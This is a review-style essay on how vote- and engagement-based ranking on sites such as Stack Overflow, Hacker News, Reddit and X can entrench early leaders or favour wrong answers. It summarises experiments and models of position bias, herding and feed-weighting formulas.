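In advertising, certainty does seem to increase engagement. *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media* (Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren, 2021) analysed brand messages on Facebook and Twitter and found that those with words such as "always", "everything" and "forever" tended to get more likes, comments and shares. The brands that use such words might have got more engagement anyway, but certainty also increased engagement in two controlled experiments. It made the brand seem more powerful, and people engaged more with brands that seemed powerful. The effect was stronger among people who are more accepting of unequal power.

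This is good evidence that wording that expresses certainty can cause engagement. It is weaker evidence about wrong answers, because nobody will check a brand's promise to love its customers forever. The explanation also differs from the confidence heuristic, since people may "like" a powerful brand without believing that it is more often right.

*Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (Soufan, 2026) found the opposite pattern in 16,695 Arabic tweets about Lebanon, collected over 35 days. The study used a list of 60 markers, such as "perhaps", "I think" and "unconfirmed", to sort the tweets into uncertain and certain. Uncertain tweets got about 25% more engagement after adjusting for length, links and whether the account was verified. Before adjustment, they had 47% more likes, 65% more retweets and 82% more replies. A feed that weights replies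 heavily would therefore tend to favour uncertain tweets even more.

The labels are a serious weakness, however. When a native speaker checked a sample, only 47% of the tweets labelled uncertain were actually uncertain, which implies that more than half of the 4,997 tweets in that group were mislabelled. Soufan argues that such errors would make the true difference look smaller than it is, which would be right if the mislabelled tweets were a random selection of the certain ones. But the classifier made many of its mistakes on news updates, and the data come from a period of heightened political discussion in Lebanon. If news updates already got more engagement than other tweets, the errors could have exaggerated the difference or even created it.

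The list also includes questions as a form of uncertainty. A question invites replies, while a hedged statement may not, so the extra engagement might have little to do with doubt. The analysis didn't adjust for follower counts either. Soufan's result is a reason not to assume that certainty gets more engagement everywhere, but it doesn't show that adding "I think" to an answer will get it more votes.

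People may also resist a style that tries too hard for attention. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) showed 203 adults mock social media posts that varied in style and accuracy. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, and even less likely if the style was clickbait. This drop was mainly among people who knew more about how news media work. Participants also found clickbait posts less truthful and less credible, and the style hurt accurate posts more than false ones. They were less willing to like or comment on false posts than accurate ones, but no less willing to share them.

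This experiment measured what people said they would do, and they may behave differently when scrolling through a real feed. It also asked about likes, comments and shares but not clicks, which clickbait is designed to attract. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines* explains that such headlines withhold something to make readers curious, as in "Why You've Never Heard of This Top Travel Destination". Readers could click on that headline, feel cheated and refuse to like the post, which would then rank high by clicks and low by likes. There is also some contrary evidence, as *The Effect of Monetary Incentives on Health Care Social Media Content* cites earlier work in which clickbait posts about health got more engagement.

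Clickbait also differs from confidence, since the travel headline contains hardly any claim, while a confident wrong answer states one plainly. The result shows that an attention-seeking style can put people off, but probably no one would see a short Stack Overflow answer that begins "Just add this line" as clickbait.

### Clear explanations and what people learn from them

Besides checking whether code runs, readers can judge whether they understood the explanation, but research on physics videos suggests that they are not very good at this.

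Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four videos about Newton's first two laws of motion. The first was a concise, correct lecture, and the second added interesting facts to it. The third instead added common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong, and the fourth covered the same misconceptions in a conversation between a student and a tutor. Everyone took the same 26-question test before and after.

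| Video | Length (min:sec) | Average gain out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Concise lecture | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Lecture with extra facts | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Lecture that refutes misconceptions | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Student–tutor dialogue | 11:22 | 4.77 |

Discussing the wrong ideas helped students learn more, and the extra time they spent on the longer videos does not alone explain the improvement. The lecture with extra facts was as long as the dialogue but produced about half the gain. In one example, a juggler has thrown a ball and it is still rising. Many students think the upward force of the throw stays in the ball and gradually runs out. The concise lecture correctly says that gravity is the only force on the ball, but a student can hear this without noticing that it contradicts what they believe.

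The paper did not measure how clear the videos seemed, so it does not show that students preferred the less effective ones. Evidence on that point is more anecdotal. In a talk transcribed in Hubstaff's *English Transcription Sample*, Muller describes students whose average score rose from 6 to 6.3 out of 26 after a video, although they thought they had learned something. One of them remembered the video saying the ball was losing force. THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) reports that some students felt they didn't need to pay much attention because they already knew the material, and that the lecture-style video left them more confident in their wrong theories.

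Those lectures were at least correct. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) tested what happens when the explanation is wrong in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. They made two videos, each just over two minutes long, with the same narrator, style and visuals. One explained force correctly, and the other taught that moving objects store force and stop when it runs out. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, to watch one of them.

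The wrong video taught its misconceptions effectively. Its viewers' scores for agreeing with them rose from 0.34 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their scores for correct knowledge hardly changed. Among viewers of the correct video, scores for correct knowledge rose from 0.45 to 0.63. But the two groups gave almost identical answers when asked whether the video was correct and easy to follow, and whether they now understood force. The wrong video's group scored 1.66 and the correct video's group 1.71, where 1 is the strongest possible belief.

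The wrong video did not feel more convincing, although Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected it to because it fits everyday experience (a bicycle does stop when the rider stops pedalling). They still suggest that learners might give such videos better ratings on YouTube, but they did not test this. Their data fit better with equal ratings, in which case likes would not show which video was right. As an example of a flawed video that people liked, they mention one from the German channel simpleclub, which says that a car "has got a lot of force". By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views and 7,441 likes against 153 dislikes, or 98% positive. Without the ratings of a comparable correct video, we cannot tell whether the error helped, hurt or made no difference.

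### Are short answers simply easier to vote on?

A short answer might also collect more votes because more people finish judging it. The programmer Paul Graham made a similar argument about Hacker News, a site he started where users submit links and vote on them. In *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (2009), he wrote that deciding whether a new theorem deserves an upvote takes some work, judging a funny cartoon takes less, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people upvote it without reading it. His "Fluff Principle" is that the links easiest to judge will take over a site that ranks by votes unless the site does something to stop them.

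This can happen even if readers like both kinds of content equally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people open both a short answer and a long one. All of them finish the short answer, but only 40 finish the long one, and half of those who finish an answer upvote it. The short answer gets 50 upvotes and the long one gets 20. Voters can also paste and run a one-line fix in seconds, whereas checking a list of conditions requires trying each one.

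Graham was drawing on two years of running the site, not on an experiment, and his experience was mixed. Weekday visitors had grown from about 1,600 to about 22,000, yet the front page had kept its quality. He credited this partly to bans on common kinds of fluff and to editors who rewrote sensational titles, but he wasn't sure why the quality had held up so well. He also thought longer comments tended to be better and long but mistaken arguments were rare. If that is also true of technical answers, readers who skip the long ones ignore a useful sign of quality.

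An experiment with Stack Overflow pages suggests that readers pay attention to explanations. In *The Impact of Surface Features on Choice of (in)Secure Answers by Stackoverflow Readers*, Van Der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2020) asked 1,188 participants to choose between answers that varied in amount of explanation, score, acceptance mark and code security. The amount of explanation significantly affected which answer people chose, while the score and the acceptance mark did not. From participants' stated reasons, the researchers concluded that the look of an answer can inspire false confidence whether or not the code works, is secure or has the community's approval.

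This makes it harder to believe that readers always want the shortest fix. But a detailed explanation can still be careless. An author can write three paragraphs on how to switch off certificate checking without mentioning what happens when an attacker is on the network. That answer would be both detailed and narrow, and it might look more trustworthy than a one-line version of the same mistake.

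The experiment also covered people who only read a page, and they may differ from those who vote. Van Der Linden and colleagues note that earlier research found the reverse pattern among people who ask and answer questions on the site. A more direct test would show half of the voters a correct answer and the other half the same answer without the sentence about when it fails, then compare the scores. None of these experiments did that, so the claim that caveats reduce an answer's votes is plausible but still an inference.

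## How does an early lead in votes or clicks become permanent?

Suppose two equally good answers to a Stack Overflow question are posted an hour apart, and the earlier one gets three votes before the later one appears. The earlier answer ranks first, so more people read it and some of them vote for it. Because votes determine the ranking, those new votes keep it on top. If votes didn't affect the ranking, position bias would only inflate the answer's vote count.

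Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, measured how an article's starting position on Hacker News affected its final upvotes. The study compared articles that had three upvotes when they entered the main ranking, within 30 minutes of submission. These articles had almost the same ranking score, so their starting positions depended mostly on what else was on the site at the time. Those that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

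A lead on Hacker News doesn't last long, because the ranking formula penalises age. Under the formula Stoddard gives, a 22-hour-old article needs roughly 100 times as many votes as a one-hour-old article to rank equally. Stack Overflow's default order has no such penalty, so an early lead there can last for years.

Voters on these sites seem to follow the order of the page. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) studied five years of activity in 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. It found that voters relied more on the order of answers as the number of answers grew. When a page had many answers, they were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared real votes with an experiment that put answers in an arbitrary order. The top answers had about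 the same advantage in both. If votes mainly reflected quality, the advantage should have been larger on the real site, where the better answers are supposed to be on top.

### Eight versions of one music market

A single website has only one history, so nobody can tell from its rankings whether the same items would win again if the site started over. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this problem by running several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the other participants among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.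 The download counts in every world started at zero.

They ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each person. The second showed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than chance would explain. Both effects were larger in the second version. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience, by its popularity in the group without counts. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

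Because the first version placed songs at random, it shows that the counts had an effect of their own. The second version also changed the positions, so it can't show how much of the extra inequality came from the counts. Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data in which the counts affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This is reassuring for music, because listeners know whether they like a song once they have heard it. But people can try a code snippet without noticing that it has a hidden bug.

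*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity and showed people the false figures. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity gradually became real, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

### What one random vote does

The counts in the music market came from real choices, but Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, assigned first votes at random, so that a comment's starting score had nothing to do with its merit. Over five months, they took 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit and gave some a false upvote, gave others a false downvote and left the rest alone.

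The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and such comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users responded by voting the comment up, so there was no lasting effect on average. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, suggested to MIT News that this asymmetry might reflect a generally positive mood on that site.

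The false votes drew more voters and also changed people's opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign that a false upvote just attracted people who tend to vote up. Similar groups of users gave a different share of upvotes when a false upvote was present.

A 25% gain can put a comment ahead of another of similar merit, but not ahead of one that would otherwise score twice as high. The effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under IT, economics, fun or general news. IT is the closest of these topics to programming answers, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that a visible score alone sways votes on code. An answer's position could still affect its votes, because people can't vote for an answer they never reach.

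### When a worse answer can stay on top for good

Whether the better answer eventually catches up depends on how much better it is. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, tested this with questions that have a correct answer, such as how many dots a picture contains. They recruited about 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A third wrote their own guesses, and the rest chose between two answers shown in random order. People chose the answer on top 52% of the time when they knew nothing about the order, and 59% of the time when it was falsely labeled the most popular.

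The researchers then fitted a model to these choices. In the model, some people pick at random. A share p of the others take the top answer whatever its quality, and the rest choose the answer closer to their own guess. The researchers estimated p at 5% without the label and 21% with it.

Suppose p is 20% and the worse answer is on top. Out of 100 readers who don't pick at random, 20 vote for it because of its place and 80 judge for themselves. The better answer catches up only if it gets more than 50 votes, so it must win over more than 50 of those 80, or 62.5%. In general, the share s of independent judges who prefer the better answer must satisfy:

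s > 1 / (2(1 − p))

People who pick at random split evenly and don't affect this threshold. Suppose p is 20% and 60% of the independent judges prefer the better answer. Out of 100 votes, that answer would get 68 from the top place but only 48 from the bottom, where it falls further behind. At this value of p, the early lead decides the outcome whenever s is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Burghardt and colleagues simulated 20,000 votes with almost the same settings and found that a slightly worse answer often still held the top place at the end. When the gap in quality was large, the better answer won reliably.

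Subtle technical errors probably fall in the range where the early lead matters. The trainee teachers in Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's study rated a wrong physics video almost the same as a correct one, which would put s close to 50% if their ratings were votes. An error that makes code crash should push s well above the threshold.

Burghardt and colleagues also tested a method that corrects for position bias. It estimates s from the votes and ranks the answers accordingly. In their simulations, it did at least as well as ranking by popularity, and often better after 20 to 50 votes. However, it would still put a wrong answer first if most readers preferred that answer.

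Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove a more general result for any number of links. They use the standard model of position bias, in which the chance of a click depends on a link's position and its fixed appeal. If a site ranks links by total clicks, the order eventually stops changing, with probability one. The final order can be any in which each link draws more clicks than the one below it.

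When a site ranks links by clicks, often more than one order can stay in place. Suppose 90% of users look at the first link and 60% at the second, and that 50% of those who look at the worse page click it, compared with 70% for the better page. If the worse page starts first, it stays there, because it gets 45 clicks per 100 users and the better page gets 42. If the better page starts first, it also stays there, with 63 clicks to the worse page's 30. If 70% of users looked at the second link, the better page would get 49 clicks from there and eventually overtake the worse one.

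An early lead is strictly permanent only in a model like this, where the set of pages and their appeal never change. On a real site, an edit or a new answer can change the order, but this may take a long time because a new answer starts at zero while the old one keeps its votes.

### Why one wrong page can draw more clicks than two correct ones

In the models so far, the loop preserves whichever item gets ahead, which could as easily be wrong as right. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that secure and insecure Java answers had similar scores overall. But *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) describes a case in which ranking by popularity systematically favours the side with fewer pages.

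Their model has M pages of two kinds, with M₀ pages of kind 0 and M₁ of kind 1. The kinds might be left-leaning and right-leaning news sites, or pages for and against a claim. Readers arrive one at a time, see the pages in order of total clicks so far, and click one. If order didn't matter, a reader would choose kind 0 with probability γ and kind 1 with probability 1 − γ, then pick at random among the pages of that kind. This gives each page a propensity φ:

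φ = γ / M₀ for a page of kind 0, and φ = (1 − γ) / M₁ for a page of kind 1

Some readers favour kind 0, some favour kind 1, and the rest are indifferent (γ = ½). Order then enters through an attention factor β, which is greater than 1. Moving a page up one place multiplies its weight by β. The probability that a reader clicks page m, which stands in place rₘ, is:

P(click on m) = β^(M − rₘ) φₘ / Σⱼ β^(M − rⱼ) φⱼ

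The sum in the denominator runs over all M pages, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are one wrong page and two correct ones, with β = 1.5 and indifferent readers. The wrong page has a propensity of 0.5, because it is the only one of its kind, and each correct page has 0.25. The weights for the first, second and third places are 2.25, 1.5 and 1. If the wrong page starts last, the products of propensity and weight from top to bottom are 0.5625, 0.375 and 0.5, for a total of 1.4375. The wrong page therefore gets 0.5 / 1.4375, or 34.8% of the clicks, and the correct page just above it gets 26.1%.

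| Place of the wrong page | Wrong page | Higher correct page | Lower correct page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 34.8% | 39.1% | 26.1% |
| Second | 48.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| First | 64.3% | 21.4% | 14.3% |

When the wrong page is in last place, it closes the gap with the page above it by about nine clicks per 100 readers. If it starts 20 clicks behind, it will overtake that page after about 230 readers. In second place it gets 48% of the clicks and the first-place page gets 36%, so it eventually takes the lead. It then gets 64.3% of the clicks, even though no reader in this example prefers wrong pages.

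The result depends on readers choosing a kind of answer before they choose a page. If they treated the three pages as equally attractive, the wrong page in last place would stay there, because it would get 1 / 4.75, or 21.1%, compared with 31.6% for the page above.

The number of pages of each kind matters too. With indifferent readers, a page of the rarer kind overtakes a page of the more common kind just above it if 1/M₁ is greater than β/M₀, or equivalently, if M₁ is less than M / (1 + β), which is 1.2 in the example. Germano and colleagues prove that below this limit, the rarer kind ends up with more than half of all clicks if there are enough readers and few of them have a firm preference. A stronger position bias makes it harder for the rarer kind to rise. If β were above 2 in the example, the wrong page would never leave last place.

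People might well choose this way when the two kinds are easy to tell apart. A parent searching for whether to vaccinate a child may want to read one page from each side, and if only one page argues against, it gets all the clicks for that side. Someone with a certificate error can see from a preview whether a page suggests installing the certificate or switching off the check. But a snippet with a hidden bug looks the same as the correct ones, so it would get no such advantage. In the model, correct pages also benefit from being rare. If most pages on a topic are wrong and a correct one visibly differs, readers who want to see both sides will push it up the ranking.

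### The experiment with cats and dogs

Germano and colleagues tested the model on 786 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants first said whether they were a "cat person", a "dog person" or neither. They then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons for photos of cats and dogs, and clicked one. The dog photos started at the bottom. In half the conditions clicks reordered the list, and in the other half it stayed fixed.

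| Dog photos out of 20 | Dog photos' share of clicks, ordered by popularity | Dog photos' share of clicks, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53% | 44% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% |
| 3 | 71% | 27% |

When popularity set the order, three dog photos together drew more clicks than 17 did. In the fixed lists, 17 drew more than three. A difference in taste doesn't explain the result, because about 55% of the participants who saw the popularity-ordered lists with three or 17 dog photos were dog people in each case. It may explain why eight photos did better than three, since 65% of the participants in the eight-photo condition were dog people.

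This supports the mechanism, but each list ran only once, with about 100 people, and such runs can differ a lot, as the music market showed. The opening question also deliberately prompted participants to think about which kind of animal they preferred, so the experiment encouraged the behaviour on which the effect depends. People looking for a fact may choose differently.

*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) presents an earlier model that connects the effect more directly to false claims. In this model, each website is more likely to be right than wrong, so a view that only a few sites hold is probably wrong, and it gets extra traffic because so few sites hold it. Germano and colleagues add that banning some sites known for false news could increase the total traffic to those that remain. This follows from the model if the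 remaining sites offer the same kind of content and readers still want it, but their experiment did not remove any options.

### When ranking by popularity helps

Popularity can also direct attention to good items. Germano and Sobbrio find that popularity ranking leads readers to the truth more often than random ranking does, as long as readers' own information is good enough and they don't care too much about having their views confirmed.

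Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, looked for the best mix of popularity and independent judgement. Each item in their model has a quality between 0 and 1, which sets how likely people are to choose it when they can't see its popularity. People choose by popularity with a fixed probability and by quality otherwise. When they choose by popularity, their chance of picking the item in place r is proportional to 1/r^α, so a larger α means they look less far down the list. With α = 1, they are a tenth as likely to pick the tenth item as the first.

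The chosen items have an average quality of about 0.67 if every choice depends on quality, because good items are only somewhat more likely to be chosen than mediocre ones. The average drops to 0.5, no better than picking at random, if every choice depends on popularity. The best results come with α = 1 and about 40% of choices based on popularity, because independent choices give good items a lead and popularity then draws more people to them. With α = 2, attention settles on the early leaders before there are enough independent choices to show which items are good.

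Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, reach a different conclusion about mild popularity bias. In their model, the system selects a few items for each user, partly by popularity, and the user chooses the best of them. If popularity doesn't affect the selection, comparing two items at a time is enough to eventually rank every item correctly, though users see many poor items along the way. With mild popularity bias (α between 0 and 1), users must compare far more items to guarantee the correct ranking. With stronger bias (α above 1), a few comparisons are enough again, but the best item takes most of the market.

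The two models differ on α = 1 partly because they use different measures of success. Nematzadeh and colleagues measure the average quality of what people choose, which can be high even if some items are ranked out of order. Gaeta and colleagues require the whole ranking to be correct. In both models, success depends on enough people judging quality for themselves. In Gaeta and colleagues' model, if too many users take the most popular item, the others can't restore the correct order however carefully they compare items. Enough independent judgment is hard to get for security flaws, because most voters can't see them.

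### Votes and quality on Reddit and Hacker News

Stoddard tested how well popularity tracks quality on Hacker News and several Reddit communities by recording votes and positions every ten minutes over two weeks in 2014. Stoddard then used a statistical model to separate each article's own appeal from the effects of its position, age and, for most of the sites, visible score. The study defined quality as the score an article would get if the same number of people saw each article, with no sign of its popularity.

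The rank correlation between this quality and the actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News. On Reddit it ranged from 0.54 for world news to 0.75 for a community that shares surprising facts. Mediocre articles seldom became the most popular, and very good ones seldom ended with low scores. These correlations are much higher than the starting-page effect would suggest, so a strong position bias doesn't have to destroy the link between votes and appeal.

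The figures may be somewhat too high because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that made up the scores, so an article that got a lucky burst of votes would look both better and more popular. But the method did well on the music-market data, where it used data from the eight worlds to predict which songs people would download from a randomly ordered list that didn't show download counts.

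Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News in those two weeks, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and hardly anyone saw the rest. Votes may therefore sort the articles that get attention fairly well but miss good ones that never get any. Reposting partly corrects this. Among popular posts in Reddit's video community whose videos had more than a million YouTube views, only 59% had succeeded on their first submission.

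Stoddard defines an article's quality as the number of votes it would get if all articles had equal exposure. The main limit of this definition for technical answers is that it measures how much voters like an answer, and they can like one that is false. Lundblad's byte formatter would probably have scored well.

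## Do recommendation feeds give false content an extra advantage?

Stack Overflow and Hacker News rank items by past votes, but a recommendation feed ranks them by predicted reactions, so it can promote a post before anyone has reacted to it. False posts might do well there simply because people like them. The algorithm gives them an extra advantage only if they would reach fewer people under a different ranking.

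*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of false news, compared fact-checked stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and found that false ones spread farther and faster than true ones. For most of those years Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order, so a ranking algorithm can't explain much of the difference. The study therefore can't settle whether recommendation feeds give false content an extra advantage.

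In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data. A cascade is the chain of reposts that starts from one post, and larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader just because of their size. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. False cascades were still larger, so people did pass false stories on more, but the stories seem to have spread in much the same way as true ones. Li, Bond and colleagues also point out in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) that the 2018 pattern doesn't hold on every platform.

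### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

Researchers can isolate part of the algorithm's effect by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that did this on Twitter. The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Milli and colleagues note that this comparison alone can't show whether the algorithm was following people's deliberate choices or their automatic reactions, so they also asked users what they wanted. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

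In 2023, a larger experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 people in the United States to one feed or the other for seven weeks (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and ranked traditional news outlets lower (Nature Asia, 2026). Both experiments show that the ranking changes what people see, but hostile posts can be accurate, and a feed with fewer newspaper articles is not necessarily less accurate.

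### Inside X's formula

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, looked for an extra advantage for false content in X's recommendation algorithm. X published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, so they could rebuild the part that scores posts and change one piece at a time. Each time a user opened the feed, the 2023 system gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. It scored each post with a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

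Here is how two posts would compare, with invented predictions:

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.135 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.435 |
| Post B | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.3375 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.4075 |

The user is two and a half times as likely to reply to B, but A ranks first because its likes and reposts make up for the difference. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes (reposts with a comment added) as thoughtful ones, because writing takes more effort than clicking. In a weighted sum, enough quick reactions can always make up for a lack of thoughtful ones.

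This helps false content only if false content attracts more quick reactions. To find out, Li and Gao used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled a post low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of publishers that outside raters consider unreliable, and high-credibility if it linked to a site on a hand-picked list of mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2% of the posts got either label.

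Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. The difference in raw numbers is small. The average low-credibility post drew 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, compared with 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts for the average high-credibility post.

On the real platform, low-credibility posts got about a third as many views on average as high-credibility posts. Li and Gao claim that the gap would have been even wider if the formula had required some thoughtful engagement. The "extra advantage" is therefore over what the same posts would get under a stricter formula, not over other posts in the feed.

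### New weights or a new formula?

Li and Gao tested this claim in a simulation. They trained a model to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes, converted each post's score into an amount of exposure, and adjusted the simulation until it matched the pattern of replies in the real data. They then ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through it 100 times under each formula.

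Giving quick reactions less weight did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and 74.3% of them left low-credibility posts better off relative to high-credibility ones than X's own weights did. The most effective combination counted only quotes, which would produce a very different feed.

They had more success with a threshold. Their formula multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on predicted replies and quotes:

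S = (Σ wₖ pₖ) × σ((T − θ) / c)

T is the part of the weighted sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and c sets how sharply the penalty begins. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) equals one half when T equals θ and approaches 1 as T rises above it.

In the example, suppose θ is 0.25, c is 0.1 and neither post is likely to be quoted. Post A has T = 0.135, so its multiplier is 0.24 and its score drops to 0.10. Post B has T = 0.3375 and a multiplier of 0.71, so its score drops to 0.29 and it now ranks first.

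In the simulation, a threshold of 2 cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 8.1% and raised high-credibility posts' share by 6.4%. These figures imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% to about 41%. Li and Gao describe such changes as narrowing the gap, although low-credibility posts started with the smaller share. Predicted engagement did not fall, but the top tenth of the ranking contained the same posts as before, so any low-credibility posts there would have stayed.

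Li and Gao found the same direction of effect in all 46 variations of their simulation. Their explanation is less certain. If low-credibility posts rise because of quick reactions, removing likes and reposts from the score should fix most of the problem, but doing so achieved only 6.9% of the threshold's effect.

Li and Gao also tried a deliberately wrong threshold, based on likes and reposts. The proper threshold had an effect of 37.8 points in the main test, and the wrong threshold's effect was 12.1 points smaller. If the two figures are comparable, the wrong threshold had about two thirds of the proper one's effect. High-credibility posts had more predicted engagement of every kind, so almost any threshold would favour them.

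Posts that relied on quick reactions ranked lower under the proper threshold and higher under the wrong one. This supports Li and Gao's mechanism, but the mechanism may explain the smaller part of the result.

### Does the threshold demote false claims?

A site's record doesn't establish whether a particular story is true, so Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts without telling it how credible the linked sites were. The threshold pushed misleading posts down slightly less than the others.

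They got a similar result with Community Notes, the fact-checks that X's users write. Of the 851 posts in the data with at least one note, 805 had been rated misleading. Posts with notes relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the threshold would again have penalised the posts with notes slightly less. People may well reply to a misleading post to correct it, and the formula counts those replies the same way it counts praise.

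Li and Gao conclude that predictions of engagement contain little information about whether a claim is true. *The Missing Link* similarly argues that users can't express a preference for something they can't see, such as whether anyone has checked the facts in an article from an unknown source. When Li and Gao added a program that judged the text itself, the combined formula pushed misleading posts down more. The program learned from only 400 rated posts, so this result is at most a sign that the approach could work.

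The simulation has other limits. All the posts came from one platform and one election. The rebuilt model predicted only four reactions, was trained on far less data than X has, and never learned from reactions to its own rankings. The simulation can therefore estimate the immediate effect of a new formula, but not the effect after users and the algorithm have adapted to each other for months. People who write posts would adapt too, since a feed that requires replies gives them a reason to provoke replies.

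### Is a reply a thoughtful response?

The threshold relies on the assumption that people who reply have thought about the post, but many replies are insults or objections. In July 2026, Nikita Bier of X compared the reply section to a "battleground" with people you don't recognise, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, provide some evidence on what replies mean. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A browser extension recorded the posts available from the accounts each person followed and the posts the algorithm showed them. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

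The researchers compared the values expressed in posts with each user's own priorities using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order of values and 0 means no relationship. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, at 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted when selecting from those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
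| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relationship to those values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike, and that the algorithm learns from this and shows them more posts like those. The 2023 weights would make this loop powerful. If a few arguments raise a user's predicted chance of replying to similar posts from 0.02 to 0.05, each of those posts gains 0.405 points, as much as it would gain from a rise of 0.81 in its predicted chance of a like.

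Nobody has yet shown that the loop exists, and Epstein and colleagues say that it needs a causal test. Their data on users' own behaviour is also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Only 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65. Stanford's summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), goes beyond the data in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of some replies, but the likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

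The study measured values, not truth, so it doesn't contradict Li and Gao's finding that high-credibility posts attract a larger share of replies. In their data, posts by accounts with more followers also drew more replies. A well-known newspaper might get many replies because people want to argue with it. A threshold based on replies could then favour reliable publishers and still fill people's feeds with posts they dislike.

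### X's weights since 2023

X released a new version of its algorithm's source code on January 20, 2026, as described in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In August it added the weights for user actions, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"): 5 for a reply or quote, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying a link to share it elsewhere, and −234 for reporting a post.

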